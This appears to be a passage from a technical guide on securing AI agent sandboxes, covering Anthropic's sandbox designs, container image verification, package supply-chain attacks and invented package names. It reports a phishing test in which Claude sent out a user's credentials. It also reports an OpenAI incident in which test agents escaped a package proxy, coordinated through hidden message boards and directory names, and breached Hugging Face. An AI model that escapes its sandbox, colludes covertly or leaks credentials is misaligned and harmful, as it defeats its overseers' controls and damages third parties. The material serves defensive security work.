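Even a perfect boundary does not prevent harm through something that the sandbox deliberately exposes. A simple model shows how much remains. Let R be the set of harmful effects within reach, meaning that code in the sandbox can get a request to whatever would carry it out. Let P be the set of harmful effects that the resource would accept, given the credentials the code can use. An effect must be in both sets to occur, so the set H of effects that can occur satisfies

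H ⊆ R ∩ P.

A sandbox mainly reduces R, while access decisions and narrower credentials reduce P.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose somebody set up the library upgrade carelessly. Besides the task's own token, the sandbox holds the developer's personal token in an environment variable. It also has a mount that gives it write access to the developer's home directory. A review identifies 50 harmful effects:

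| Harmful effect | Number | Careless setup | Without the personal token | Also without the home directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a bad upgrade branch or open a misleading pull request | 2 | possible | possible | possible |
| Delete a branch, overwrite a branch or change settings in any of ten repositories | 30 | possible | refused | refused |
| Damage any of eight important folders in the home directory | 8 | possible | possible | out of reach |
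| Alter any of six tables in a database that accepts all requests from the office network | 6 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |
| Publish a false version of any of four packages | 4 | refused | refused | refused |
| Effects in both R and P | | 40 | 10 | 2 |

In the careless setup, R contains 44 effects and P contains 46, with 40 in both. Removing the personal token leaves R unchanged, because the sandbox can still connect to the code-hosting service. But the service now refuses 30 of the requests, so P falls to 16 and the overlap to 10. Removing the mount takes eight of those ten effects out of R, leaving two in both sets. These two use permissions that the task needs, so whoever reviews the pull request has to catch them.

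If the personal token had been in a file in the home directory, removing the mount alone would have reduced the overlap from 40 to 2.

A real assessment would also weigh the effects by how much harm they do, since one overwritten branch may matter more than everything else in the table. The bound holds only while the sandbox is intact, because a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor can add effects to R that nobody listed. A stolen token also works from another machine, outside the sandbox's limits, so a leaked credential should count as every effect it permits.

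### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has used a different boundary for each of three products. The products also differ in where they run the control loop, the software that passes the model's proposals to tools and returns the results. A loop inside the boundary is subject to the same limits as the code it launches, while a loop outside can make exceptions to them.

The chat service claude.ai runs generated code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and keeps the files only for the session. The whole agent, including its control loop, also runs on Anthropic's servers, so the code cannot damage the user's computer, but the agent cannot work on files stored there. The sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another.

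Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, where it needs real files and tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, its process sandbox by default lets commands read most of the disk, but write only in the project folder and contact only approved domains. The control loop runs outside the sandbox and determines whether the sandbox applies to each command. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may propose rerunning it without the sandbox, which requires the user's permission, unless that option is disabled. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules.

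If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The Open Container Initiative's rules forbid this for containers. A setting in Claude Code turns the warning into a hard failure. Timing can also undermine a boundary. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code processing input from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one case, it ran commands from the project's settings. Anthropic now delays that step until the user agrees.

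Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced this sandbox and reported the 84% fall in permission prompts mentioned earlier. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal usage and measures interruptions, not harm. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. But the sandbox's settings then matter more, because nobody reviews each command before it runs.

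Claude Cowork is for general office work, and many of its users cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary without exceptions. The first version ran everything, including the control loop, in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access the chosen work folder and a settings folder but no other host files. No component outside it could let a command bypass the boundary. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operated outside the guest kernel and would have kept working if the agent had gained administrator rights in the virtual machine.

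With this design, if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no agent, not even one to help find the fault. Anthropic moved the control loop out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, this version reads and edits files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local plug-ins directly on the user's computer rather than in the virtual machine, under the application's own permission checks.

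Cowork now runs in the cloud by default and keeps the local design only for existing desktop installations. In the cloud, the control loop and the code run together again, in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. When a session needs a local file, it sends a request to the desktop application, which can open only folders the user has connected.

The Cowork virtual machine also hid the activity inside it from endpoint detection tools, which many companies install to look for signs of attack on each computer. These tools could detect only a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Moving sessions to the cloud does not fix this, because they then run on machines outside the customer's control. gVisor has a similar effect, since its processes do not appear in the host's process list, although it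 includes a monitoring feature that can help detect intrusions.

### The phishing exercise

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack that arrives through the user. In a controlled exercise, the researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions.

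An access check based on the user's identity would have passed, because the employee was entitled to read the file and had submitted the instruction personally. Anthropic's safeguards in the model are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and the user appeared to want this. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The 25 runs show that a company cannot count on the model to refuse, but they all used one well-made prompt, so they do not measure how often phishing succeeds in general.

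The theft would have failed if the sandbox had hidden the credentials file from the agent or if the network policy had blocked the outside address.

Claude Code's default sandbox settings would not guarantee either limit. They allow commands to read most of the disk, so someone has to make sure the credentials folder is excluded. When a command tries to connect to a new domain, the sandbox asks the user, who in this case would be the employee who had just agreed to run the attacker's instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator can deny access to particular folders and have the sandbox block unlisted domains without asking the user.

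### Rollback and remote effects

When the damage stays inside the sandbox, recovery can be easy. A snapshot records a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices at one moment, along with a separate copy of the files it has changed. If the new library version breaks the environment, the supervising program can restore a snapshot from before the installation and let the agent try again. Platforms also use snapshots to save time, installing packages once and then starting many copies within milliseconds. AI Engineer warns that these copies can share random seeds and cryptographic tokens that should be unique.

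A snapshot does not include folders that the sandbox shares directly with the host. In Docker's sandboxes, edits to such a folder appear immediately on the developer's computer. If the agent changes a build script there, the developer may later run it outside the sandbox, with all of the developer's permissions. Docker advises reviewing changes before running modified code, and offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy.

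A sandbox has even less control over remote services. Suppose the agent asks the code-hosting service to open the pull request. The service opens it, but the connection fails before its reply arrives. After a minute, the supervising program stops every process and restores an earlier snapshot, but the pull request still exists. The timeout showed only that no reply had arrived, not whether the request had succeeded.

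Rollback can then cause a second mistake. If the control loop was inside the virtual machine, the restored agent has no record of the request and may send it again. A loop outside the virtual machine keeps the record, but the record shows only a request without a reply. AI Engineer recommends giving each intended operation a fixed identifier, so that services that support this can detect repeats. The service must tie that check to the change itself, because an entry in the agent's own log does not prevent a duplicate. If the outcome is unclear, the supervising program should query the service before retrying.

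Reversing an accepted change requires a new action, such as closing the pull request or deleting the branch. That action needs its own permission and may fail. The policy for the library upgrade lets the agent open a pull request but not close one, so a person would have to close it. Doing so would not retrieve copies that others had already downloaded or undo anything that automated tests had done with the code. Withdrawing a credential can also fail. AI Engineer cites a case from the documentation for Vault, a secrets management system, in which an expired database credential was not revoked because the database was unavailable.

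The supervising program can reduce the problem by delaying the push until the installation and tests have finished. Until then, restoring a snapshot can undo the agent's work, provided the agent works on a private copy and contacts no service that changes anything on its behalf.

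## Verifying the runtime image

The supervising program creates the sandbox for the library upgrade from a runtime image, which supplies the shell, the installer and the test tools. If somebody has tampered with that image, hostile code is inside the sandbox before the agent runs its first command. That code can read the repository and use every credential and connection the task allows. The supervising program therefore has to check that the image it starts is the approved one.

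### How an image gets its digest

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) defines the usual image format. The files come in layers, each an archive that adds, changes or deletes files relative to the layer below. A settings file holds defaults for starting the container, such as the user account, the environment variables and the first program to run. A manifest lists the settings file and the layers by their digests.

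To calculate a digest, software passes the exact bytes of a file through a hash function, normally SHA-256, which turns input of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. Finding two different inputs with the same result should be infeasible. The image digest is the digest of the manifest. If M is the manifest, C the settings file, L₁ to Lₙ the layers and H the hash function, then

image digest = H(M), where M contains H(C), H(L₁), …, H(Lₙ).

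Suppose an image has two layers, one with the operating system's files and one with test tools, and somebody changes a single character in one test script. With invented digests, shortened to four digits, the result might be:

| Part | Approved image | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, operating system | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| Layer 2, test tools | 7be0 | e52f |
| Settings file | 03da | b816 |
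| Manifest (the image digest) | 5f2a | c97d |

The second layer's contents have changed, so its digest changes. The settings file changes too, because it lists a hash of each uncompressed layer. The manifest lists both new digests, so its own digest also changes. Comparing the manifest's digest with the expected one therefore checks every file in the image. OCI recommends that a program check the size of whatever it downloads, then recalculate the digest. If the program received the expected digest by a secure route, it can accept matching content from an untrusted server.

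Publishers often offer an image for several types of processor. According to Docker's documentation, the image's name then points to an index, which lists one image digest per platform. The index also has its own digest, so the approval record must make clear which digest it contains. Otherwise a check may compare the index's digest with that of the image for one processor and report tampering where there is none.

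### Tags that move

A registry, the server that stores images, translates a tag such as "latest" into a digest. Anyone who can publish to the repository can usually point the tag at a different image. A security team might test agent-runtime:latest on Monday, when it points to 5f2a, and approve it under that name. If somebody publishes a new version under the same tag on Tuesday, a sandbox that starts on Wednesday contains c97d, although the name in the start command still matches the approval. Pinning avoids this by putting the digest in the start command.

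In April 2026, an attacker moved tags in this way for KICS, a Checkmarx tool that scans configuration files for security mistakes. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), the attacker used stolen publisher credentials to point five existing tags, including "latest", at malicious images and to add two new tags. The altered tool still scanned files, but it also sent the results, which often contain passwords and keys, to the attacker. Anyone who had pinned an earlier digest would still have received the genuine image.

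Docker spotted the new images within about half an hour, but some users had already downloaded them. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack* that an automated update service at the password-manager company Bitwarden pulled a malicious KICS image, and that attackers then hijacked Bitwarden's command-line program, which was downloaded 334 times before the episode ended. Pinning gives little protection if an updater can replace the pinned digest without review.

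Some registries let publishers make tags immutable, so that nobody can move them. A new tag can still point to a malicious image, as the two extra KICS tags did. Pinning would not have protected a company that first adopted KICS during that half hour, because the company would have approved and pinned the attacker's image. A company needs evidence of where an image came from before approving its digest.

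### The signature and the signer

A digital signature on the digest can provide some of that evidence. With Sigstore, an open-source signing system, publishers do not have to protect a long-lived key. The signer, a person or an automated release workflow, logs in and creates a single-use key. As Chainguard explains, a certificate authority called Fulcio certifies the key, and a public log called Rekor stores the signature. Sigstore advises publishers to sign a digest and never a tag, because the tag might point to something they did not mean to sign.

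Anyone can produce a valid signature under their own identity, so a check has to specify whose signature to accept. The command in Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* requires both the signer's identity and the login service that confirmed it.

The protection a signature check gives depends on what an attacker has stolen. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. According to GitHub's advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), they used stolen credentials to trigger the project's own release workflow, which produced version 0.69.4. Three days later they used a separate stolen credential to push versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 straight to Docker Hub, Docker's public registry. The advisory lists a signature only for 0.69.4. A rule requiring a signature from Trivy's release workflow would have refused the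 later versions but probably accepted 0.69.4.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the "latest" tag pointed to malicious content several times, but users who referred to Trivy images by digest were safe throughout. For older versions, GitHub's advisory suggests checking when they were signed as well as who signed them. The signatures on version 0.69.2 all date from 1 March, before the attack.

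A registry login is weaker evidence of who published an image than a signature is. *Docker Hub Security Advisory* (Lechner, 2026) describes a flaw that existed from August 2024 until Docker fixed it on 30 September 2026. When a user converted an account into an organisation, Docker Hub could reassign the account's access tokens to another user without that user's consent. Anyone who still held such a token could potentially publish images under that other user's name. *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Docker found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

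Signatures can also be missing by accident. *Docker Hub Immutable Tags* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a release workflow that published an image under five tags and then tried to move a sixth, which was immutable. The registry rejected the change, and the workflow stopped before signing the image. One of the five published tags was also immutable, so it will always point to an unsigned image. Five weeks later the workflow published another unsigned image without any tag conflict, because it still published images before signing them. Anyone checking the image from outside cannot tell such an accident from an attack, so they have to refuse the image in both cases.

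### The record of the build

Provenance is a record of which build service produced an image, from which source code and with which parameters. It is usually an in-toto attestation, a signed statement that ties claims to a particular digest. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework specifies what the record should contain and grades the build services that produce it.

The provenance helped to expose the KICS attack by showing that the images came from an unfamiliar source repository, created only a day before. Docker also found no matching release in the genuine repository and quarantined the images. An automatic rule that accepted only builds from Checkmarx's repository would have rejected them immediately, including those under the two new tags.

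Provenance can be accurate even when the software is malicious. In May 2026, attackers got their code into the release workflow of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious files. The files were packages rather than images, but they came with the same kind of provenance record. Each had a valid attestation with the correct build service, repository and workflow, so comparing these with the expected values would not have exposed the attack.

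SLSA (2026) attributes the failure to the build service, which met SLSA's Level 2. That level requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot tamper with files that another will reuse, and no build can access the signing credentials. The attackers had tampered with such files and accessed the credentials. SLSA says a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack, but that even Level 3 does not establish that the source code is harmless. Another clue was that both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, but standard verification tools do not check for this.

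### Refusing an image at creation

A failed check protects the sandbox only if it stops the sandbox from starting. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, an admission rule examines each request to create a workload and can refuse it. For the library upgrade, the rule might look like this in a simplified notation:

```
image:       company/agent-runtime
digest:      sha256:5f2a...
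signed by:   release workflow of company/agent-runtime
built from:  company/agent-runtime, main branch
applies to:  every container in the sandbox

otherwise:   refuse
```

Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, supports rules of this kind. One example in its documentation applies to all images and requires an attestation signed by a specific workflow on the main branch of a specific repository. It also sets a condition on the build type.

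Requiring a fixed digest is stricter, but somebody has to update the rule for every release. A rule that checks only the signer and the source admits new releases automatically, and would probably have admitted Trivy 0.69.4.

The rule must also ensure that the image it checks is the image that starts. If it looks up a tag, verifies the result and passes the request on unchanged, the machine that creates the container will look up the tag again and may get a different image. Replacing the tag with the verified digest prevents this. If the rule cannot reach the registry to complete its checks, it should refuse the request.

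Policies for agent sandboxes can easily omit checks on the image. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* requires gVisor and forbids mounting host directories or running processes as administrator, among many other controls. Its developers test it by submitting forbidden configurations and confirming that Kubernetes rejects them. But none of the listed controls concerns the image, and the example of a compliant sandbox identifies all three of its images by tag, so a tampered image could pass. The policy checks the helper containers that run before or alongside the main one, and an image rule should cover them too.

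The supervising program should also log the digest of the image it actually started. Robert, writing about the KICS attack, observes that teams often do not know which tag they pulled, when they pulled it, or which digest it had. Without that record, they cannot tell whether they ran the malicious image. Copies can also remain in local caches after an image is deleted from the registry.

### Rebuilding from source

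A reproducible build lets other people check the build service. If the same source code, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes, they can rebuild the image on separate machines and compare the digests. Code that an attacker inserted during the original build would cause a mismatch.

Ordinary image builds rarely pass this test. When Mikhalev's workflow built the same commit twice within minutes, the second build had a different digest. Harmless details such as timestamps can cause this. The settings file may include the creation time, which OCI includes in the hashed content, and file archives contain timestamps too. An installation step may also fetch a newer package the second time. A publisher who wants reproducible images has to keep all of these the same across builds.

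Compression can also cause a mismatch, because the manifest normally contains digests of compressed layers. The hashes in the settings file cover the uncompressed layers, so they still match if only the compression differs. The rebuilder can compare both sets of hashes to tell whether the files themselves have changed.

An independent build can help even if nobody compares digests. Homebrew, a package manager, compiles Trivy from source itself, and GitHub lists users of Homebrew's official version as unaffected by the attack. The attackers' release workflow downloaded the malicious code during the build, so the code was not in Trivy's main branch. If they had added it to the main branch, Homebrew would have compiled it too, and a reproducible build would have matched the malicious image.

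### What a matching digest does not cover

A matching digest shows that an image has the approved contents, but those contents may still have vulnerabilities. *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (Davison, 2026) reports that only one image in ten was fully up to date in an analysis with a Kaspersky tool. Researchers also keep finding flaws in the software in pinned images after it has been approved. Finding the affected images requires an inventory of the software in each one.

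An approved image may also contain a secret that its publisher left there by mistake. Researchers at Stony Brook University tested this with 300 decoy images. Markovic (2026) reports in *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* that bots began abusing one cloud key 7.86 seconds after its image went live. If a runtime image contains such a key, the agent in every sandbox created from it can access the key. Checking the digest won't reveal the problem, because the image still matches the approved one.

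The settings in an image are mostly defaults. According to OCI, whoever creates the container can choose a different user, working directory or first program, and can supply other environment variables. A container can therefore start as administrator even if its image specifies an ordinary user. If the approved first program applies extra restrictions before it launches the agent's tools, a replacement program can skip them. None of these changes alters the image digest, so the supervising program has to check the start settings separately.

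Mounts can hide parts of the image. Suppose the approved test tools are in /opt/tools, and somebody mounts a directory from the host at that path. The sandbox will run the host's copies, while the approved ones remain intact but hidden.

### Snapshots and reused sandboxes

The image digest identifies the files a sandbox starts with. A container normally saves its changes in a separate writable layer, so if the agent installs a new library, the sandbox's files change but the digest doesn't. These changes disappear at teardown if the sandbox lasts for only one task, but many platforms keep them. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* is designed for long-running containers that retain their state. Ray, a framework for distributed computing, has an example that suspends an agent's sandbox to a memory snapshot between turns and resumes it later.

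Suppose the library's installation script alters the test program and leaves a process running in the background. A snapshot taken afterwards preserves both. When the sandbox resumes, a check of its image still succeeds because the image has not changed.

A snapshot therefore needs its own digest, covering the memory, the device state and the changed files. The supervising program can calculate this digest when it saves the snapshot and sign a record that also names the original image, the task and the time. Before resuming the snapshot, the program recalculates the digest and refuses to continue if it does not match the record. Code in the sandbox must not be able to reach the record or the signing key, or it could approve its own changes.

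This check detects tampering in storage, but not problems already in the sandbox when the supervising program saved it. The safest snapshot to reuse is one taken after installing approved packages and before running any code from a task. A snapshot taken midway through the library upgrade should be used only to resume that same upgrade. Its memory may also contain credentials, so the snapshot needs the same protection as they do.

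A sandbox can become outdated before it is used. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* describes a "warm pool" of sandboxes prepared in advance so that tasks start faster. If a company withdraws its approval of an image, an admission rule will block new sandboxes that use it, but won't remove those already in the pool. The supervising program should check the image digest again when it assigns a sandbox to a task, and destroy any sandbox whose image is no longer approved.

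## Verifying the packages installed

The library upgrade needs software that is not in the runtime image, so the image check does not cover it. The agent uses a package manager (such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python) to download version 4 of the parser library.

Besides running code during installation, a package can bring in many others. The parser depends on packages that have dependencies of their own. Attackers used this in March 2026 against axios, a popular JavaScript library. According to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, they hijacked a maintainer's account and published versions with one hidden extra dependency, which delivered the malware. A reviewer who read only axios's own code could have missed the malware.

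The set of packages also changes during the task. If a test fails because a tool is missing, the agent may install it or follow the setup steps in the project's documentation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of attacks through setup instructions, reports that agents follow such steps without questioning the package's name, source or version. It cites earlier tests in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against strong defences, but the same payload succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when hidden in documentation.

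### Lock files and bills of materials

A project usually lists its dependencies as ranges, such as "parser, version 4 or later", so installing them on different days can produce different packages. A lock file records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, usually with a hash of each downloaded archive. The next installation fetches those versions, recalculates the hashes and stops if one differs. This requires running the package manager in a strict mode. npm's ordinary install command may rewrite the lock file, whereas its "ci" command stops if the lock file doesn't match the list of dependencies.

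The library upgrade has to change the lock file, and the agent can write to the repository. If the agent produces the new lock file and the supervising program checks the installed packages against it, a match shows only that the agent installed the packages it listed. A trusted program outside the sandbox should therefore resolve the new dependency tree, preferably without running any package's code, and submit the additions for approval. The agent's sandbox then installs from the approved copy.

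A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and often their hashes. It can include operating-system packages and programs copied in by hand, which a project's lock file leaves out. A bill of materials supplied with the runtime image describes only the image, so the supervising program needs a second one after the agent has installed its packages. If researchers later find a flaw in a package, the stored inventories show which tasks used it.

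### Comparing the two sets

Let K be the set of approved packages and I the set of installed ones, where each entry consists of a name, a version and a hash. Two subtractions find every difference:

I \ K = installed entries that are not approved

K \ I = approved entries that are not installed

A package whose name appears in both results is altered. If the name appears only in the first, the package is unexpected, and if it appears only in the second, the package is missing. With invented packages and shortened hashes, the check for the library upgrade might produce this:

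| Package | Approved | Installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| parser | 4.0.1, a71c | 4.0.1, a71c | match |
| grammar | 1.2.0, 5d09 | 1.2.0, 5d09 | match |
| dates | 2.1.0, 77c2 | 2.3.0, c4e6 | altered version |
| http-client | 5.2.0, e830 | 5.2.0, 19bf | altered contents |
| test-runner | 7.0.3, 0b5e | none | missing |
| fast-strings | none | 1.0.0, 8f3d | unexpected |

Both sets have five entries, so counting packages would not show that they differ. I \ K contains dates 2.3.0, the http-client with hash 19bf, and fast-strings. K \ I contains dates 2.1.0, the http-client with hash e830, and test-runner. Since dates and http-client appear in both results, fast-strings is the only unexpected package and test-runner is the only missing one.

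The http-client entry is the most worrying, because the package has the approved version number but different contents. There may be an innocent reason, such as a separate build for another type of processor, but the supervising program should stop the sandbox until somebody has found it. It should also stop the sandbox for fast-strings. The package's code may already have run, so uninstalling it would not be enough. It is safer to destroy the sandbox, find out what requested the package and replace any credentials the package could have accessed. The installer probably ignored the lock file when it installed a newer version of dates. The supervising program can reinstall from the lock file in a fresh sandbox or submit the new version for approval. A missing test-runner is less dangerous but makes the test results unreliable, so the agent should not open a pull request based on them.

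The list of installed packages must also come from a trustworthy source. Hostile code in the sandbox could edit the package manager's records, so a program outside the sandbox should read the files directly. The hash in a lock file normally covers the downloaded archive, so the program has to compare the installed files with the contents of that archive. The first check works best after the download and before the tests. A second check before the push covers whatever the agent installed in between.

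### Install scripts

The first check comes too late if the packages run code during installation. Until this year, npm ran install scripts from every package in the dependency tree by default. *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GitHub, which runs npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem". The default changed on 8 July, according to Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026). npm now runs a dependency's scripts only if the project explicitly allows them, and it also blocks the automatic compilation of native code, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). A rival package manager, pnpm, had made the same decision in January 2025.

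Robert points out that npm still runs the project's own scripts. An agent that can edit the project can edit those too, and may also be able to add a package to the project's list of approved scripts. The scripts and the list both need to be protected from the agent or reviewed after each change. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned in February that packages fetched directly from a Git repository could also run code during installation, even with scripts disabled, and introduced an option to refuse such packages.

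Turning scripts off gives the supervising program time to compare the two sets before any of the new code runs. It does not make a malicious library safe, because the tests will load its code soon afterwards.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of the invented names on a public registry and wait for somebody to install the package, a tactic known as slopsquatting. The first large study of these invented packages tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open models were invented.

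Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models produced 199,840 answers to programming questions in Python and JavaScript. In November Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods per registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The share of invented references ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap of 2024 had disappeared among leading models. However, the best of them did no better than the best model of 2024.

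All five models invented 104 names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models, although registry rules make some of the names unavailable. Registration seems rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were on a registry about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

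The list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. Churilov found no sign that this led to registrations, but the comparison could only have detected a rise from about 1% to more than 10%.

These rates are a poor guide to what an agent installs today. They may be too high, because the models already have successors and Churilov did not test agents, which can look up a name before using it. But the prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the models' training data, which would make the rates too low.

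The prompt strongly affects how often a model invents package names, at least for small models. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) used 300 prompts to test models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented names at rates of 0% to 10% on routine tasks and 40% to 73% on prompts written to elicit invented names.

Checking that a package exists is a weak defence on its own, because installing an unregistered package fails anyway and the check passes once an attacker has registered the name. The check still helps keep invented names out of a project's files, where they could remain until an attacker registers them. Raj and Sahu add a classifier that judges packages by ten features of their names and registry records. An approved set of packages avoids the classifier's guesswork, because it excludes invented names whether or not anyone has registered them.

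### Old versions and new ones

An agent can choose a real package but the wrong version of it. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave agents 60 tasks that called for a feature but never mentioned a package, and ran each task three times. They counted a version choice as stale if it excluded the latest release. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 made a stale choice in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

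Most of these errors came from agents relying on memory. Every run involving GitHub Actions, a system for automated workflows, used a stale version, because GitHub Actions has no install command that looks up the current version and the agents typed one they remembered. No run used a stale version of an npm or Python package, where the agents mostly used commands that check the registry. A stale version is not necessarily vulnerable, and the agents chose a few deliberately for compatibility.

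YUL is a check in the software around the model. Before the agent can save a list of dependencies or run an install command with a fixed version, YUL looks up the latest release, blocks anything older and gives the agent the version to use. In separate runs with YUL active, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale cases and DeepSeek in 52 of 54.

The latest release of a package is the one that the fewest people have examined, so many package managers can ignore releases younger than a set age, a delay often called a cooldown. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, traces one early version to 2019, when the update service Depfu offered it to reduce update requests. Cooldowns have since become a security measure. Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that added or extended the feature between September 2025 and February 2026. pnpm has enforced a 24-hour wait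 by default since April, while npm's is optional. In July GitHub set a three-day default for Dependabot, its service for proposing updates.

Waiting before installing a new release can help because researchers usually catch malware in popular packages quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The malicious axios versions, for example, disappeared within hours. Amazon Web Services found that a one-day delay would have blocked every attack on its own list, including several with valid provenance. Both lists include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they provide little evidence about malware that goes unnoticed for a month.

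A delay based on age also fails if an attacker replaces the contents of an existing version, as Schneider says happened with Trivy. Hashes in a lock file protect against this.

YUL conflicts with a cooldown because it would steer the agent to the latest release even if that release was published an hour ago. Sharma and colleagues object that a cooldown keeps known flaws in a project for longer. A project can combine the two rules by requiring the newest release that has passed the waiting period, with an exception for urgent security fixes that somebody has reviewed. For the library upgrade, that rule belongs in the program that prepares the new lock file.

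### A private mirror

Companies often enforce such rules on a private mirror, a server that supplies packages to all their sandboxes. The sandboxes then don't need access to public registries, and the mirror can reject unapproved packages or keep copies of ones that a registry later deletes. Some mirrors hold a fixed collection. Others act as a proxy and cache, fetching a package from the public registry when somebody first requests it and storing it for later requests. A proxy is more convenient, but it needs an internet connection, which puts every sandbox that can reach it one step from the internet.

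### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used a proxy of this kind, a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory, in the environment where it trains and tests models. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages through the proxy. The tests that led to the incident came from ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its products.

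Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy to reach the internet through it. They then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Response |
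|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the proxy asking other agents for a missing file | None recorded |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the proxy | An internal team noticed around this time, but its warning signs did not trigger a wider response |
| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator rights on the proxy | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
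| 4–6 July | Their heavy use made the proxy crash | OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaw and reported it to JFrog |
| 8 July | They reached the internet again and started a new message board, a day after tests resumed | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
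| 19–21 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI stopped the tests, connected the two incidents and disclosed its role |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with limited internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its packages and container images were clean.

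The agents were supposed to work separately, each in its own sandbox. But they all used the same proxy, and OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write files there, so they could leave one another notes without exploiting a security flaw. After the rebuild removed that credential, they put messages in directory names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the new board between 8 and 13 July, with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents had first noticed the others because the cache showed which packages other sandboxes had fetched.

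This is the first leak Lampson described in 1973, in which a program writes to storage that an outsider later reads. The board made the agents far more capable, since one could pass on a discovery before its own task ended, but it also spread the search for shortcuts. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

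The proxy put the contents of sandboxes at risk, as well as their isolation. From 9 July, one agent's workload got the proxy to store an image the agent had made under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. Pinning the genuine image's digest would have protected against the substitution.

On 20 July OpenAI required microVMs for all workloads in this research environment, initially denied them all outbound network access, and blocked the package proxy. It later removed the proxy from the environment and added a second, independent layer of network controls outside the sandbox. JFrog fixed the flaws in Artifactory 7.161. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, staff had already received an alert in June and allowed the test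 to continue.

### Mirrors and caches in the trusted computing base

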